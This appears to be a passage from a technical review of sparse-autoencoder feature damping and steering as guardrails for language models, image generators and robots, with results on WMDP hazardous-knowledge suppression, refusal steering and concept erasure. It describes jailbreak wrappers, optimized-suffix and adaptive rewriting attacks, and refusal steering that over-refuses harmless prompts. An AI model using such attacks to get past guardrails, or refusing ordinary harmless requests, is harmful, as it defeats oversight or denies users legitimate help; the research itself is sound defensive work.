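*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a hidden phrase that makes a model switch languages, and distinguishes two roles a latent can play. A latent is a detector if it reliably separates prompts with the phrase from those without it. It is a causal handle only if zeroing it suppresses the switch, or if adding its direction causes the switch without the phrase.

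A label usually describes the text that activates a latent, which can differ from the latent's effect on the output. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's misalignment experiment, GPT-5 described the latent with the largest attribution as "long-form political argumentation", based on the passages where it was most active. Steering with that latent made the model's answers provocative and aggressive, often with violent rhetoric. An operator searching the labels for aggression could easily have missed it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes the same mismatch as a label that names an "activation regime" and not a "causal axis".

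Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared interpretability with usefulness for steering across 90 SAEs for three language models. They measured interpretability much as Bricken and colleagues did, by how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from its description. To measure usefulness, they amplified latents and had a judge rate whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

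Wang and colleagues then kept only latents that, when amplified, greatly changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.33 out of 2. Among these latents, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence against choosing an SAE by its interpretability score. It is weaker evidence about how to choose latents for a guardrail, because Wang and colleagues compared whole SAEs, not latents within one SAE, and they amplified concepts instead of suppressing them.

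A latent that steers the model easily can still be a poor choice. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a latent whose decoder direction has many close neighbours can need much less steering strength than an isolated one to change whether a model refuses. Pushing along a crowded direction also pushes along its neighbours, so some of the effect may come from other concepts.

### From an always-on clamp to a trigger

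Farrell and colleagues' clamp acts on any token where a chosen latent is active, whatever the rest of the text is about. A history question that mentions natural selection would therefore get the same edit on those words as a question about making a virus more dangerous.

Khoriaty and colleagues raised the threshold a latent must exceed to trigger the clamp because they found that latents were rarely exactly zero, which is strange for a sparse code. They also tried separating detection from action. When any chosen latent exceeded the threshold, they clamped a different latent, labelled as refusal, to a negative value. This should, if anything, make refusals less likely, so the edit may have worked mainly by disrupting the model. In an adversarial test, the edited model produced gibberish.

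Muhamed and colleagues' method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, looks at the whole sequence before acting:

```
ρ(x) = share of tokens in x on which at least one chosen latent is active
τ    = 95th percentile of ρ over the retain set

if ρ(x) > τ:  set every chosen latent to −c on every token of x
otherwise:    change nothing
```

Suppose the threshold is 12%, with five of 100 retain passages above it. A 40-token history question activates a chosen latent on 3 tokens, so ρ is 7.5%, which is below the threshold, and the model runs unedited. An always-on clamp would have changed those 3 tokens. A 40-token question about toxins activates chosen latents on 14 tokens, so ρ is 35%, which is above the threshold. If there are 20 chosen latents, the method sets all 20 to −c on all 40 tokens.

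The threshold has to come from data because the share of ordinary tokens on which at least one latent is active depends on which latents are chosen. If 20 latents were each active on 1% of ordinary tokens, independently of one another, at least one would be active on 18% of those tokens (1 − 0.99²⁰). When Muhamed and colleagues chose latents by label, they used no retain data and instead tried a range of thresholds. The best was 60% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity, so an operator can't set the threshold from labels alone, even good ones.

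The rule also discards information, because it counts a token once whether one latent is barely active or ten are strongly active. The share also depends on length. A 60-token question about toxins inside a 1,000-token harmless document contributes at most 6 percentage points, too few to reach 12% on its own.

### When a threshold is the best rule

Muhamed and colleagues defend the threshold with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_F(x) and p_R(x) be the probabilities of a sequence x under the forget and retain distributions. The lemma implies that the best rule for a given false-alarm rate flags the sequences with the highest ratio p_F/p_R.

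For example, suppose ρ is low, medium or high with probability 80%, 15% and 5% on retain text, and 10%, 30% and 60% on forget text. The ratios of forget to retain probability are 0.125, 2 and 12. If the operator can accept false alarms on 5% of retain texts, flagging the high group catches 60% of forget texts. Flagging a random third of the medium group instead causes just as many false alarms but catches only 10%.

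To get from this to a threshold on ρ, the theorem assumes that p_F(x)/p_R(x) = g(ρ(x)) for some function g that never decreases. If so, the sequences with the highest ratios are those with the highest ρ. For the general proof, let A* be the set of sequences above the threshold τ*, A the set flagged by any rival rule with no more false alarms, and k = g(τ*). The quantity p_F − k p_R is at least zero inside A* and at most zero outside it. Adding it up over the sequences on which the rules differ gives

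```
P_F(A*) − P_F(A) ≥ k (P_R(A*) − P_R(A)) ≥ 0
```

so the rival catches no more forget sequences than the threshold does.

The assumption requires any two texts with the same ρ to have exactly the same ratio, whichever latents are active in them and however strongly. This is much stronger than assuming that forget texts tend to have higher ρ. For example, a text that strongly activates a toxin latent on a tenth of its tokens would have to be no more suspicious than one that weakly activates a general biology latent on a tenth of its tokens. Where that is false, a rule that weights latents differently, like the one in Fang and colleagues' streaming safeguard, could catch more forget texts at the same false-alarm rate.

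Another theorem compares the trigger with an always-on clamp. If some retain texts but no forget texts have a ρ between zero and the threshold, the trigger edits as many forget texts as the clamp and fewer retain texts. If some forget texts fall in that range too, the trigger misses them. The theorem counts edited texts, not edited tokens, and Dynamic SAE Guardrails changes every token in a text it flags by mistake.

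### Deciding while the text is still being generated

A whole-sequence rule is easiest to apply when the sequence is complete. Muhamed and colleagues' tests on hazardous knowledge use multiple-choice questions, so the model has the full question and all the options before it answers. In a chat, most of the text to be judged doesn't exist yet when generation begins.

The operator can use the prompt alone to decide whether to switch on damping. *REINS* (2026) averages the latents over the prompt and measures how closely the result lines up with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. It uses the threshold that catches the most harmful prompts while keeping false alarms on harmless prompts within a fixed limit. But checking only the prompt misses an answer that drifts into a harmful topic later.

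The alternative is to recompute ρ after every token. With a 12% threshold and a 200-token prompt on which no chosen latent is active, the share doesn't pass the threshold until the 28th token of the answer, even if a chosen latent is active on every answer token. After a 5-token prompt with no active latents, one active token is enough. Repeated checks also raise the false-alarm rate above 5%, because harmless text has many chances to cross a threshold meant for one check. An operator could correct this by recording the highest ρ reached in each retain passage and setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of those peaks.

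When the trigger fires halfway through an answer, the model has already processed the earlier tokens without the clamp. The operator has to either rerun them with the clamp or leave them unedited, in which case later tokens can still attend to them. If the edit works, the new text moves off the topic, ρ falls, and the clamp switches off, which may let the topic return. Keeping the clamp on until the answer ends would prevent this but would make each false alarm more harmful.

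Streaming classifiers that read the text itself face a similar problem because they have to judge an answer before seeing the rest of it (*FreoStream*, 2026). *SentGuard* (2026) waits for the end of each sentence, and on average detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences. An SAE trigger could also wait for the end of each sentence, since the share of active tokens is more stable over a sentence than over a word or two.

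It could also give more weight to recent tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, built such a memory into a method that decides at each token whether to add a fixed steering vector. Let e_t be how far the current activation falls short of a target along the steering direction. The method keeps a running average of this error and turns it into a probability of steering:

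```
ē_t = (1 − β) ē_(t−1) + β e_t
p_t = p_0 + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t      (limited to between 0 and 1)
```

Here p_0 is a baseline, and the two κ's set how strongly the method reacts to the current error and to the average. The average covers roughly the last 1/β tokens, so a long harmless prompt no longer hides a recent change of topic. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the feedback stays stable for a range of settings, assuming the activation responds linearly to steering. In tests on toxicity and emotion, the method changed the output more than steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens did, and the memory helped most when only a few tokens could be steered.

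However, they calibrated it to steer a fixed share of tokens, whereas a guardrail should edit almost nothing in a harmless answer and as much as necessary in a harmful one. A guardrail's threshold would therefore still have to come from retain text.

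## How well does it suppress a concept in language models, and at what cost?

Most measurements of suppression in language models come from multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. On these questions, zeroing a latent has had little effect, while clamping it to a large negative value has brought scores close to guessing. Scores on unrelated questions stay almost the same when the edit applies only after a trigger condition is met, but drop much more when it applies to every input. Few experiments have examined the free-form text an edited model generates, which is what a guardrail is meant to control.

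### Measuring suppression and damage

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that indirectly measure dangerous knowledge. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each. Raw scores include lucky guesses, and guessing alone would get 25% right on average, compared with 44% for gemma-2b-it.

Farrell and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. A model that always picks "A" is right in 6 of the 24 orders, and one that guesses at random each time has about one chance in 280 trillion of getting all 24 right. The filter left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it. The paper's count for gemma-2-2b-it is 1,522 out of 1,273, which is impossible. Muhamed and colleagues kept 522 using the same filter and model, so the extra digit is probably a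 misprint. The unedited model scores 100% on the kept questions by construction, and a model that has to guess should score about 25%.

The filter removes lucky guesses, but a model can still pass it by using patterns in the answer options. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. When Farrell and colleagues hid the question and showed gemma-2b-it only the options, it still chose the correct answer in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172 questions (23%). Answering those 39 questions may require much less knowledge of biology than it appears to.

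To measure side effects, researchers use MMLU, a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects. Farrell and colleagues chose US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and filtered the questions the same way. They also measured how much the edit raised the model's prediction loss on 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text.

Feature damping is usually compared with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method. RMU changes the weights in a few layers so that text from the forget set produces distorted activations, while text from the retain set produces nearly the same activations as before.

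### How strong the edit has to be

Farrell and colleagues examine latent 9163 in gemma-2b-it in the most detail, which is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They gave the model a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats (the correct answer was A) and set the latent to a range of values wherever it was active.

| Value given to the latent | Model's answer |
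|---|---|
| 0 | A, with probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | Probability starts moving from A to C |
| −18 to −20 | C, with probability above 0.99 |

The latent's highest natural value on WMDP-Bio text is 10.88, so reversing the answer required clamping it to a negative value nearly twice that size. Prediction loss on web text barely rose over this range, and scores on the unrelated MMLU questions did not drop until the clamp went beyond −30.

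With the clamp on, the model became as sure of a wrong answer as it had been of the right one. The clamp worked in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options. For other latents and questions, that number ranged from 2 to 24, so a test with a single order can make an edit look much better or worse than it is.

One latent covers only part of a field, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in gemma-2-2b-it. Clamping 10 gave the best balance between suppression and prediction loss. The clamps lowered WMDP-Bio scores about as far as RMU did and added less loss on web text, but they led to more wrong answers on unrelated MMLU questions. Farrell and colleagues judged the side effects to be similar to or larger than RMU's.

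In a related search on gemma-2b-it, 3% to 5% of the candidate latents greatly increased loss without improving suppression. Random directions worked as well as the chosen latents in that model, so the gemma-2-2b-it results are better evidence that the choice of latents matters.

Zeroing has succeeded at a different task, stopping Gemma 2 9B from giving opinions on religion and politics. In an experiment presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025, researchers chose which latents to zero by comparing sentences with and without the topic, and had another language model judge the answers. On prompts designed to draw out such opinions, the edited model complied better and wrote more coherently than a model that had only been told not to give them. Its answers to neutral questions about mathematics, science and history stayed good.

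The two tasks differ in how much the edit has to change the model's output. A model can answer a political question acceptably in many ways without giving an opinion, so making the opinion less likely may be enough. In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is already in the prompt, and the score changes only if another letter becomes more likely than the correct one. Latent 9163's question started with a probability above 0.99 on A, so the edit had to shift the odds by a factor of about a hundred before the score could change.

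The number of latents may matter too. The evidence that zeroing fails comes mainly from one latent, whereas the workshop researchers tried several layers and numbers of latents and picked the best combination. If a topic is spread over many latents, zeroing one leaves the others active. Gemma 2 9B is also larger than the two models that Farrell and colleagues tested. Neither group varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which explains the difference.

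### What a trigger adds

Muhamed and colleagues compared their triggered clamp, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, with the always-on clamp, RMU and several other fine-tuning methods on gemma-2-2b-it. They tried many settings for each method and reported the one with the lowest WMDP score among those that kept at least 99% of the general score. They ran the comparison on WMDP-Bio and again on the benchmark's cybersecurity questions, 275 of which passed the 24-order filter.

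| Method | Biology: hazardous questions | Biology: general questions | Cybersecurity: hazardous questions | Cybersecurity: general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always-on clamp | 59.22% | 99.03% | 52.73% | 99.19% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |
| Triggered clamp | 29.64% | 99.34% | 26.74% | 99.73% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so these percentages understate the gap between the methods. If the edited model guesses at random on every question it can no longer answer, a score of 29.64% means it can still answer about 6% of the biology questions, compared with 33% under RMU and 46% under the always-on clamp.

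Muhamed and colleagues chose the settings using the test questions, which inflates every method's results. This probably doesn't explain the triggered clamp's lead, because RMU and the always-on clamp had more settings to choose from. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RMU may have done poorly on cybersecurity because the forget set for that subject was smaller.

The trigger helps mainly by allowing a stronger edit with little loss in the general score. The best always-on setting for biology clamped 5 latents at −200, while the best triggered one clamped 20 at −500. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the trigger from their own method, clamps stronger than −100 still suppressed the hazardous answers but also lowered the general score, which had stayed above 99% with the trigger. Their way of choosing latents also helped, giving WMDP-Bio scores 8% lower on average than choosing by frequency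 at equal clamp strength.

The general score of 99.34% corresponds to two wrong answers out of 305, both on human ageing. The trigger is supposed to leave general questions unedited, so this score mostly reflects how rarely the trigger fires on them. It is little evidence of how well the model performs once the clamp is on.

The general questions also leave out the hardest cases. In the biology test, human ageing is the closest subject to the suppressed topic. For the cybersecurity test, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology, which removed the closest subject. Neither test measures how often the guardrail spoils the answer to a harmless question about microbiology or network security, which an operator would want to know.

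The trigger's 5% false alarm rate on Wikipedia passages may not hold for other kinds of text. Muhamed and colleagues measured the share of tokens that activate a chosen latent in Wikipedia passages and in MMLU questions, and found a total variation distance of 0.38 between the two distributions. An event's probability can differ between the distributions by at most this distance, so the threshold could in principle flag up to 43% of MMLU questions (5% plus 38%). The high MMLU score suggests that it flagged far fewer, but an operator would need to check the rate on real users' prompts.

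Khoriaty and colleagues tested clamps with a raised activation threshold on gemma-2-2b, the base model without chat training. They used all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, including those the model may have answered by luck, and 725 general questions.

| Edit | Hazardous biology | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.60% | 57.10% |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% |
| Clamping 5 chosen latents | 29.85% | 55.17% |
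| Clamping a refusal latent when any of 10 chosen latents is active | 27.18% | 53.52% |

They combined the two columns into a single score, which they call alignment:

```
R         = (accuracy after edit − 0.25) / (accuracy before edit − 0.25)
            (limited to between about 0 and 1)
alignment = R_general × (1 − R_hazardous)
```

The refusal clamp has the highest alignment score at 0.82, followed by RMU at 0.81 and the ordinary clamp at 0.80. It ranks first because it suppresses slightly more of the hazardous answers, even though it loses about 12% of the model's above-chance general score. The ranking isn't reliable. With 725 general questions, the sampling error on accuracy is nearly 2 percentage points, which changes the alignment score by about 0.05. Some of that error cancels because every method answered the same questions, but the gaps between the methods' scores are still small.

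Khoriaty and colleagues also point out that the comparison may favour their method on subjects close to biology, because they trained RMU with Wikipedia as the retain set but chose their latents using harmless biology texts.

Even so, the labels of the five clamped latents suggest that clamping them also harms answers on related topics. The labels cover the coronavirus pandemic, viral RNA, viral infections, the spread of disease, and respiratory conditions and their treatment. A question about asthma medicine or a school's pandemic rules could easily activate one of these latents, and the clamp would then set it to −300. Most such damage would not show up in the general test, which covers history, geography, computer science and human ageing.

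### The cost of an edit that is always on

An operator can strengthen a wanted behaviour instead of suppressing an unwanted concept. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. They listed the latents active while the model refused one such request, raised them one at a time, and chose latent 22373, which had the strongest and most consistent effect. They then held it at a fixed high value on every input and kept the reconstruction error.

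| Condition | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Latent held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

We would expect an edit that promotes refusal to cause some extra refusals of harmless prompts. The losses in mathematics and general knowledge are more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the edited model's answers to these tests. The model gave more wrong answers, even in subjects unrelated to safety, and on MMLU it became much more likely to pick option C.

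To check whether the damage was specific to refusal, they amplified a latent for Western philosophy. The model's general ability fell even further in some tests, and its output included the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a latent to a high value, whatever its topic. It also occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, where amplifying refusal raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 59%.

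The plain safety instruction barely lowered scores on the general tests. It also worked slightly better against attacks that escalate over several turns of conversation. These attacks succeeded 56% of the time on average against the unedited model, 33% with the latent held at 12, and 29% with the instruction.

A gentler edit did better against one family of automated attacks, which append text that a program has optimized to make the model comply. When O'Brien and colleagues held two latents at 4 instead of one at 10 or 12, the success rate of attacks optimized against Phi-3 Mini fell from 54% to 13%. The MMLU score fell by only 3 points, and GSM8K rose slightly.

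O'Brien and colleagues forced the latent to a high value everywhere, while damping changes nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive, so these losses don't directly estimate how much damping would degrade performance. They are more relevant to false alarms in a system like Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which overwrites the chosen latents on every token of a flagged text. A user whose harmless prompt is flagged could get answers at least as poor as those in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

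Assogba and colleagues tested whether using an SAE helps compared with editing activations directly. They took 808 harmful requests, wrapped or rewrote each one with 12 kinds of jailbreak, and used half of the requests for testing. Their method adds a fixed amount to each latent they selected with paired prompts. The main alternative skips the SAE and adds the average activation difference between paired prompts directly to the activation. Since the decoder is linear apart from its offset, both methods add one fixed vector to the activation at every ordinary token, and the SAE affects only that vector's direction.

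They scored safety from 0 to 100 by how little harmful help the model's answers gave. They also measured MMLU, instruction following and fluency. The table compares two simpler defences with the safest setting at which none of these three scores fell by more than 10 points.

| Model | Unedited | With SAE | Without SAE | Reminder in the prompt | Separate classifier on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
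| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

The SAE version beat the direct edit on all four models, though only negligibly on Gemma 2 9B. It also generalized better to kinds of jailbreak that Assogba and colleagues had not used to choose the latents. On Llama, however, a reminder to behave responsibly improved safety more, without reducing general ability. The separate classifier did best on every model at this level of damage, but Assogba and colleagues assigned it the unedited model's ability scores and so did not count harmless prompts that it would block.

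The SAE edit hurt instruction following most, lowering it by 7 to 9 points at these settings, while MMLU fell by less than 3. Stronger settings raised safety to about 99 on every model, but fluency dropped to between 0 and 20 out of 100. Incoherent output gets a high safety score because it gives no harmful help.

An attacker who adapts to the model makes the trade-off worse. Assogba and colleagues had a second language model rewrite each request for up to twenty rounds in response to the target's answers, which cut the unedited models' safety to between 17 and 22. When damage was limited to 10 points, the SAE edit raised safety to between 25 and 36, and the direct edit raised it to between 18 and 24. With a 25-point limit, the SAE edit raised safety to between 63 and 68 on three of the models, but only to 34 on Gemma 2 9B.

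Assogba and colleagues think that earlier SAE edits did poorly because they changed only a handful of latents. In their own tests, a strong effect often required changing tens to hundreds. O'Brien and colleagues got a better result by gently raising two latents, which fits this explanation, although it involved a different attack. Careful selection also mattered. When Assogba and colleagues chose latents without word matching or statistical tests, the edited Llama model became safe but nearly useless.

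All 25 top-ranked latents in Llama were less active when the request was inside a jailbreak, so the defence worked by raising their activations again. Its success is evidence for SAE steering more than for damping.

### What multiple choice leaves out

The model answers a multiple-choice test with single letters, so the test cannot show whether the trigger would detect a hazardous topic that first appears in the model's own answer, or whether the clamp would keep working over several paragraphs.

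A low score can also come from several failures. The model may no longer be able to use the knowledge, may confidently choose a wrong option, as it did with latent 9163 clamped, or may favour one letter whatever the question. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it chose "A" on 62% of questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. A model that favours one letter might still be able to explain the correct answer in its own words.

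The best WMDP-Bio result may partly reflect general disruption. About 23% of the filtered questions were answerable from the options alone in gemma-2b-it. If the share is similar in gemma-2-2b-it, a model that answered those questions from clues in the options and guessed on the rest would score about 42%. With the triggered clamp, the model scored 29.64%, so the clamp may have damaged its ability to use the clues as well as its knowledge of biology. The estimate is rough because the models differ and some of the clues may require knowledge of biology to use.

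This kind of damage would be obvious immediately in free text. Khoriaty and colleagues took one WMDP-Bio question and ran an automated search for added text that would make the model answer it. The unedited model produced text on related biology, while both the clamped model and the RMU model produced gibberish. An operator might accept gibberish in reply to an attack, but editing activations was appealing because the model could continue its answer without the unwanted part.

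Muhamed and colleagues tested free conversation with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's replies over two turns. The guarded model scored 7.78 out of 10 and the unedited one 7.36. But MT-Bench uses ordinary prompts that should seldom trigger the guardrail, so the result mainly shows that the guardrail did no visible harm while it was off.

Their closest test of suppression in open-ended text used MUSE, a benchmark for removing particular documents from a model. They fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on BBC news articles or on the Harry Potter books, then used the triggered clamp to suppress what the model had learned. The score for knowledge of the news articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, and for the books from 33.9 to 1.8. Knowledge of the material the model was meant to keep fell by 4% for the news and rose by 5% for the books.

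The clamp was much less effective against word-for-word recall, reducing the score for reproducing passages by only about 44% for the news and 45% for the books. For the news, Muhamed and colleagues had already lowered the trigger's threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile because this removed more of the memorized text, which suggests that some passages had not activated the trigger at the higher threshold.

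## Does it work in image generators and robots?

Editing SAE features in image generators can remove an object or an artistic style from the pictures they produce, but removing an object often leaves grey patches or other visible damage. In robots, damping a few risky concepts has sharply reduced dangerous actions, although the dictionary of concepts used in that work didn't come from an SAE.

### A value for every place and step

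The image generators in these experiments are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of many steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. At every step, the model's layers hold a grid of activations, one for each patch of the image. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained SAEs on a 16-by-16 grid in the open model Stable Diffusion. Each SAE encodes the 256 activations separately, so a latent has its own value at each location and step.

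This lets an operator damp a concept only where it appears. Cywiński and Deja overlaid the values of their chosen latents on the images. Butterfly latents were active on the butterfly whatever the picture's style, and brick-style latents were active on brick-patterned backgrounds. Some latents are active mainly in the early steps and others in the middle and late ones, so the best latents for a concept can change as the picture forms.

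### SAeUron's recipe

The model's cross-attention blocks bring the prompt into the image. Cywiński and Deja disabled them one at a time to decide where to edit, then trained one SAE on the block that mattered most for objects and another on the block that mattered most for styles. Each SAE has 20,480 latents.

They then score each latent for each concept at each step. If m_i is latent i's average value at that step, the score is

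```
score_i = m_i(concept) / Σ_j m_j(concept)  −  m_i(other) / Σ_j m_j(other)
```

The first term is the latent's share of all SAE activity on images with the concept, and the second is its share on other images. The method excludes dead latents and the most frequently active 1%, then takes the highest scorers. During generation, it edits a chosen latent only at locations where its value is above its average for that step:

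```
z_i' = γ · m_i(concept) · z_i        (γ is negative)
```

Suppose a latent averages 2 on images with the concept and has a value of 3 at some location. With γ = −10, its new value is −10 × 2 × 3 = −60. If both the average and the current value were twice as large, the new value would be four times as large. The method keeps the reconstruction error and adds about 2% to generation time.

Cywiński and Deja tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. When a style is removed, classifiers check whether that style, the other styles, and the objects are still recognizable. They run the equivalent checks when an object is removed. The table compares SAeUron with SalUn, the best competing method overall, which retrains selected weights.

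| Task and method | Removed concept not recognized | Same kind still recognized | Other kind still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Styles, SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Objects, SAeUron | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Objects, SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

Editing one latent with γ = −1 was enough to remove each style. Cywiński and Deja also removed 49 of the 50 styles at once with little harm to the remaining one. Removing objects required 1 to 30 latents and multipliers from −5 to −30, tuned separately for each object, and SalUn still did better on all three measures.

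Zeroing barely worked. Averaged over cats, dogs and towers, it made the object unrecognizable in at most 8.7% of images, even with 30 latents zeroed at once. Using γ = −5 on the same 30 latents did so in 91.7%. In language models, it was unclear whether zeroing had failed because researchers had zeroed too few latents, but for these objects, at least, zeroing more didn't help.

Removing one object can also severely damage similar ones, which the averages don't show. When Cywiński and Deja removed cats, the classifier recognized none of the dogs and only 3% of the rabbits, although the other 19 objects still averaged about 87%. Removing fish left 4.6% of rabbits and 10.6% of frogs recognizable. For cats and dogs, they traced the problem to latent 17704, which is active on the heads of both animals and is selected by score for both during the first ten steps. The latents chosen for later steps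 separate the two animals well, but too late to prevent the damage.

On a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the method reduced the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 18, the fewest of any method compared. It hardly affected broader categories such as hate, harassment and violence. A detector flagged 44.6% of images as inappropriate, compared with 46.9% without the edit. Cywiński and Deja attribute the weak effect to their latents corresponding to visual parts such as ears or whiskers, which hate and harassment lack.

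### Using latents to find a concept, but not to remove it

UnlearnCanvas counts an object as removed if its classifiers fail to recognize it, so a picture passes even if it has a grey blob where the horse should be. *Look But Don't Touch* (Cassano et al., June 2026) measured this kind of damage in four systems, which suppress concepts in two ways.

One strategy shifts the original activation by a fixed amount along the concept's decoder direction, at every location where the latent is above its average. The researchers used it with guided SAEs, which are trained with concept labels, and with an SAE for SDXL Turbo, a newer model that can generate an image in one step. The other strategy multiplies the chosen latents by a negative number and replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction. They used it for SAeUron and for *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025), which uses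 labels in training to tie each concept to a single latent.

For each object, they compared activations before and after the edit at the locations where the SAE detected the object. They measured how many individual numbers in the edited activations fell outside the original distribution, and how many activations had lengths outside their original distribution. They also used a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to check for blobs, ghostly silhouettes and blank images. It flagged 2% of unedited pictures from Stable Diffusion and 1% from SDXL Turbo.

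| System | Strategy | Numbers out of range | Lengths out of range | Pictures with artifacts | With patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Edited reconstruction | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | Edited reconstruction | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Guided SAE | Shift | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | Shift | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

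The last column shows their alternative, which uses the SAE only as a detector. At each step, the method marks every location where a chosen latent is above its average, along with the neighbouring locations. It then replaces the activation at each marked location with one from a random unmarked location in the same picture. Because the replacement comes from the model's own computation, it is much less likely to be out of range. The method also has no multiplier to tune.

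Pictures improved with little loss of suppression. For SAeUron, the share of pictures without a recognizable target object fell from 87.2% to 85.4%, while the share with the right style rose from 74.1% to 86.6%. Guided SAEs gained most on removal, from 78.1% to 94.0%. On SDXL Turbo, both methods left the object recognizable in about 86% of pictures, so the low artifact rate there isn't much of a success.

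People saw even more damage in SAEmnesia's pictures than Qwen did. On a subset of 150 images, a majority of 18 annotators found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures and 10% of those made with patch replacement. Qwen had flagged 39.5% of SAEmnesia's. In a second study, 26 people gave 1,183 judgments on pairs of pictures. They preferred patch replacement in 75% of judgments and SAEmnesia in 4%, and rated both pictures bad in another 20%.

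Patch replacement depends on good detection. With SAeUron's latents, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Damping a concept only where it appears is also difficult, because information about an object spreads into nearby patches. When Cassano and colleagues replaced the marked locations but not their neighbours, the object became unrecognizable in only 49.1% of pictures.

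They conclude that SAEs are good at finding concepts in diffusion models, but that a latent that detects a concept may not be good for controlling it. They attribute the artifacts to writing an edited reconstruction back into the model, which pushes the activation outside the range the model normally works with.

The evidence for the practical conclusion is strong, but the explanation is less certain. Cassano and colleagues' formula for the reconstruction strategy omits the error term that SAeUron's own method includes. The SAE for objects leaves about 18% of the activation variance unexplained, so if their tests followed the formula, some of the damage came from discarding the error. The omission might also explain why their version of SAeUron preserved styles much less well than the published one (74.1% against 95.6%). But the shift strategy keeps the error and still produced artifacts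 in 43% and 61% of pictures, so the missing term can't be the only cause.

All four systems steer strongly against the concept, and that is the more likely common cause. But the link between range and damage is loose. Guided SAEs had nearly all their lengths out of range, yet had the lowest artifact rate of the four before patch replacement. Cassano and colleagues did not set out to test damping by a factor between 0 and 1, which would move the activation much less. Judging by Cywiński and Deja's results with zeroing, such damping would probably leave the object in the picture.

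### Damping risky concepts in robots

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, built a guardrail that edits the model's last activation before it becomes an action.

The researchers had a vision-language model list the objects and entities in the robot's training scenes, such as bowls, knives and gasoline. For each of 128 concepts, a language model wrote roughly 40 instructions mentioning it and gave the concept a harm weight w between 0 and 1. The researchers ran the instructions through the robot model and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which each concept's activations varied most. These directions form the dictionary.

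At each decision, a fitting procedure called ElasticNet looks for coefficients z whose weighted sum of directions comes close to the activation h, with penalties that keep most coefficients at or near zero. The guardrail then works as follows:

```
harm score:      s = Σ w_i |z_i|     over the harmful concepts
if s > 0.85:     multiply z_i by 0.4 for the 8 concepts with the largest w_i |z_i|
new activation:  h' = D z' + (h − D z)
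```

Here D is the matrix of directions, and the last term keeps whatever the dictionary does not capture. The score uses absolute values because the sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary.

Suppose gasoline has weight 0.9 and coefficient −0.8, a stove has weight 0.3 and coefficient 0.6, and a bowl has weight 0. The harm score is 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90, so the guardrail damps gasoline's coefficient to −0.32 and the stove's to 0.24. It doesn't change the bowl's coefficient, and the robot keeps going instead of halting.

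Wen and colleagues tested this on household tasks they had made dangerous, for example by asking the robot to put a can of gasoline on a lit stove.

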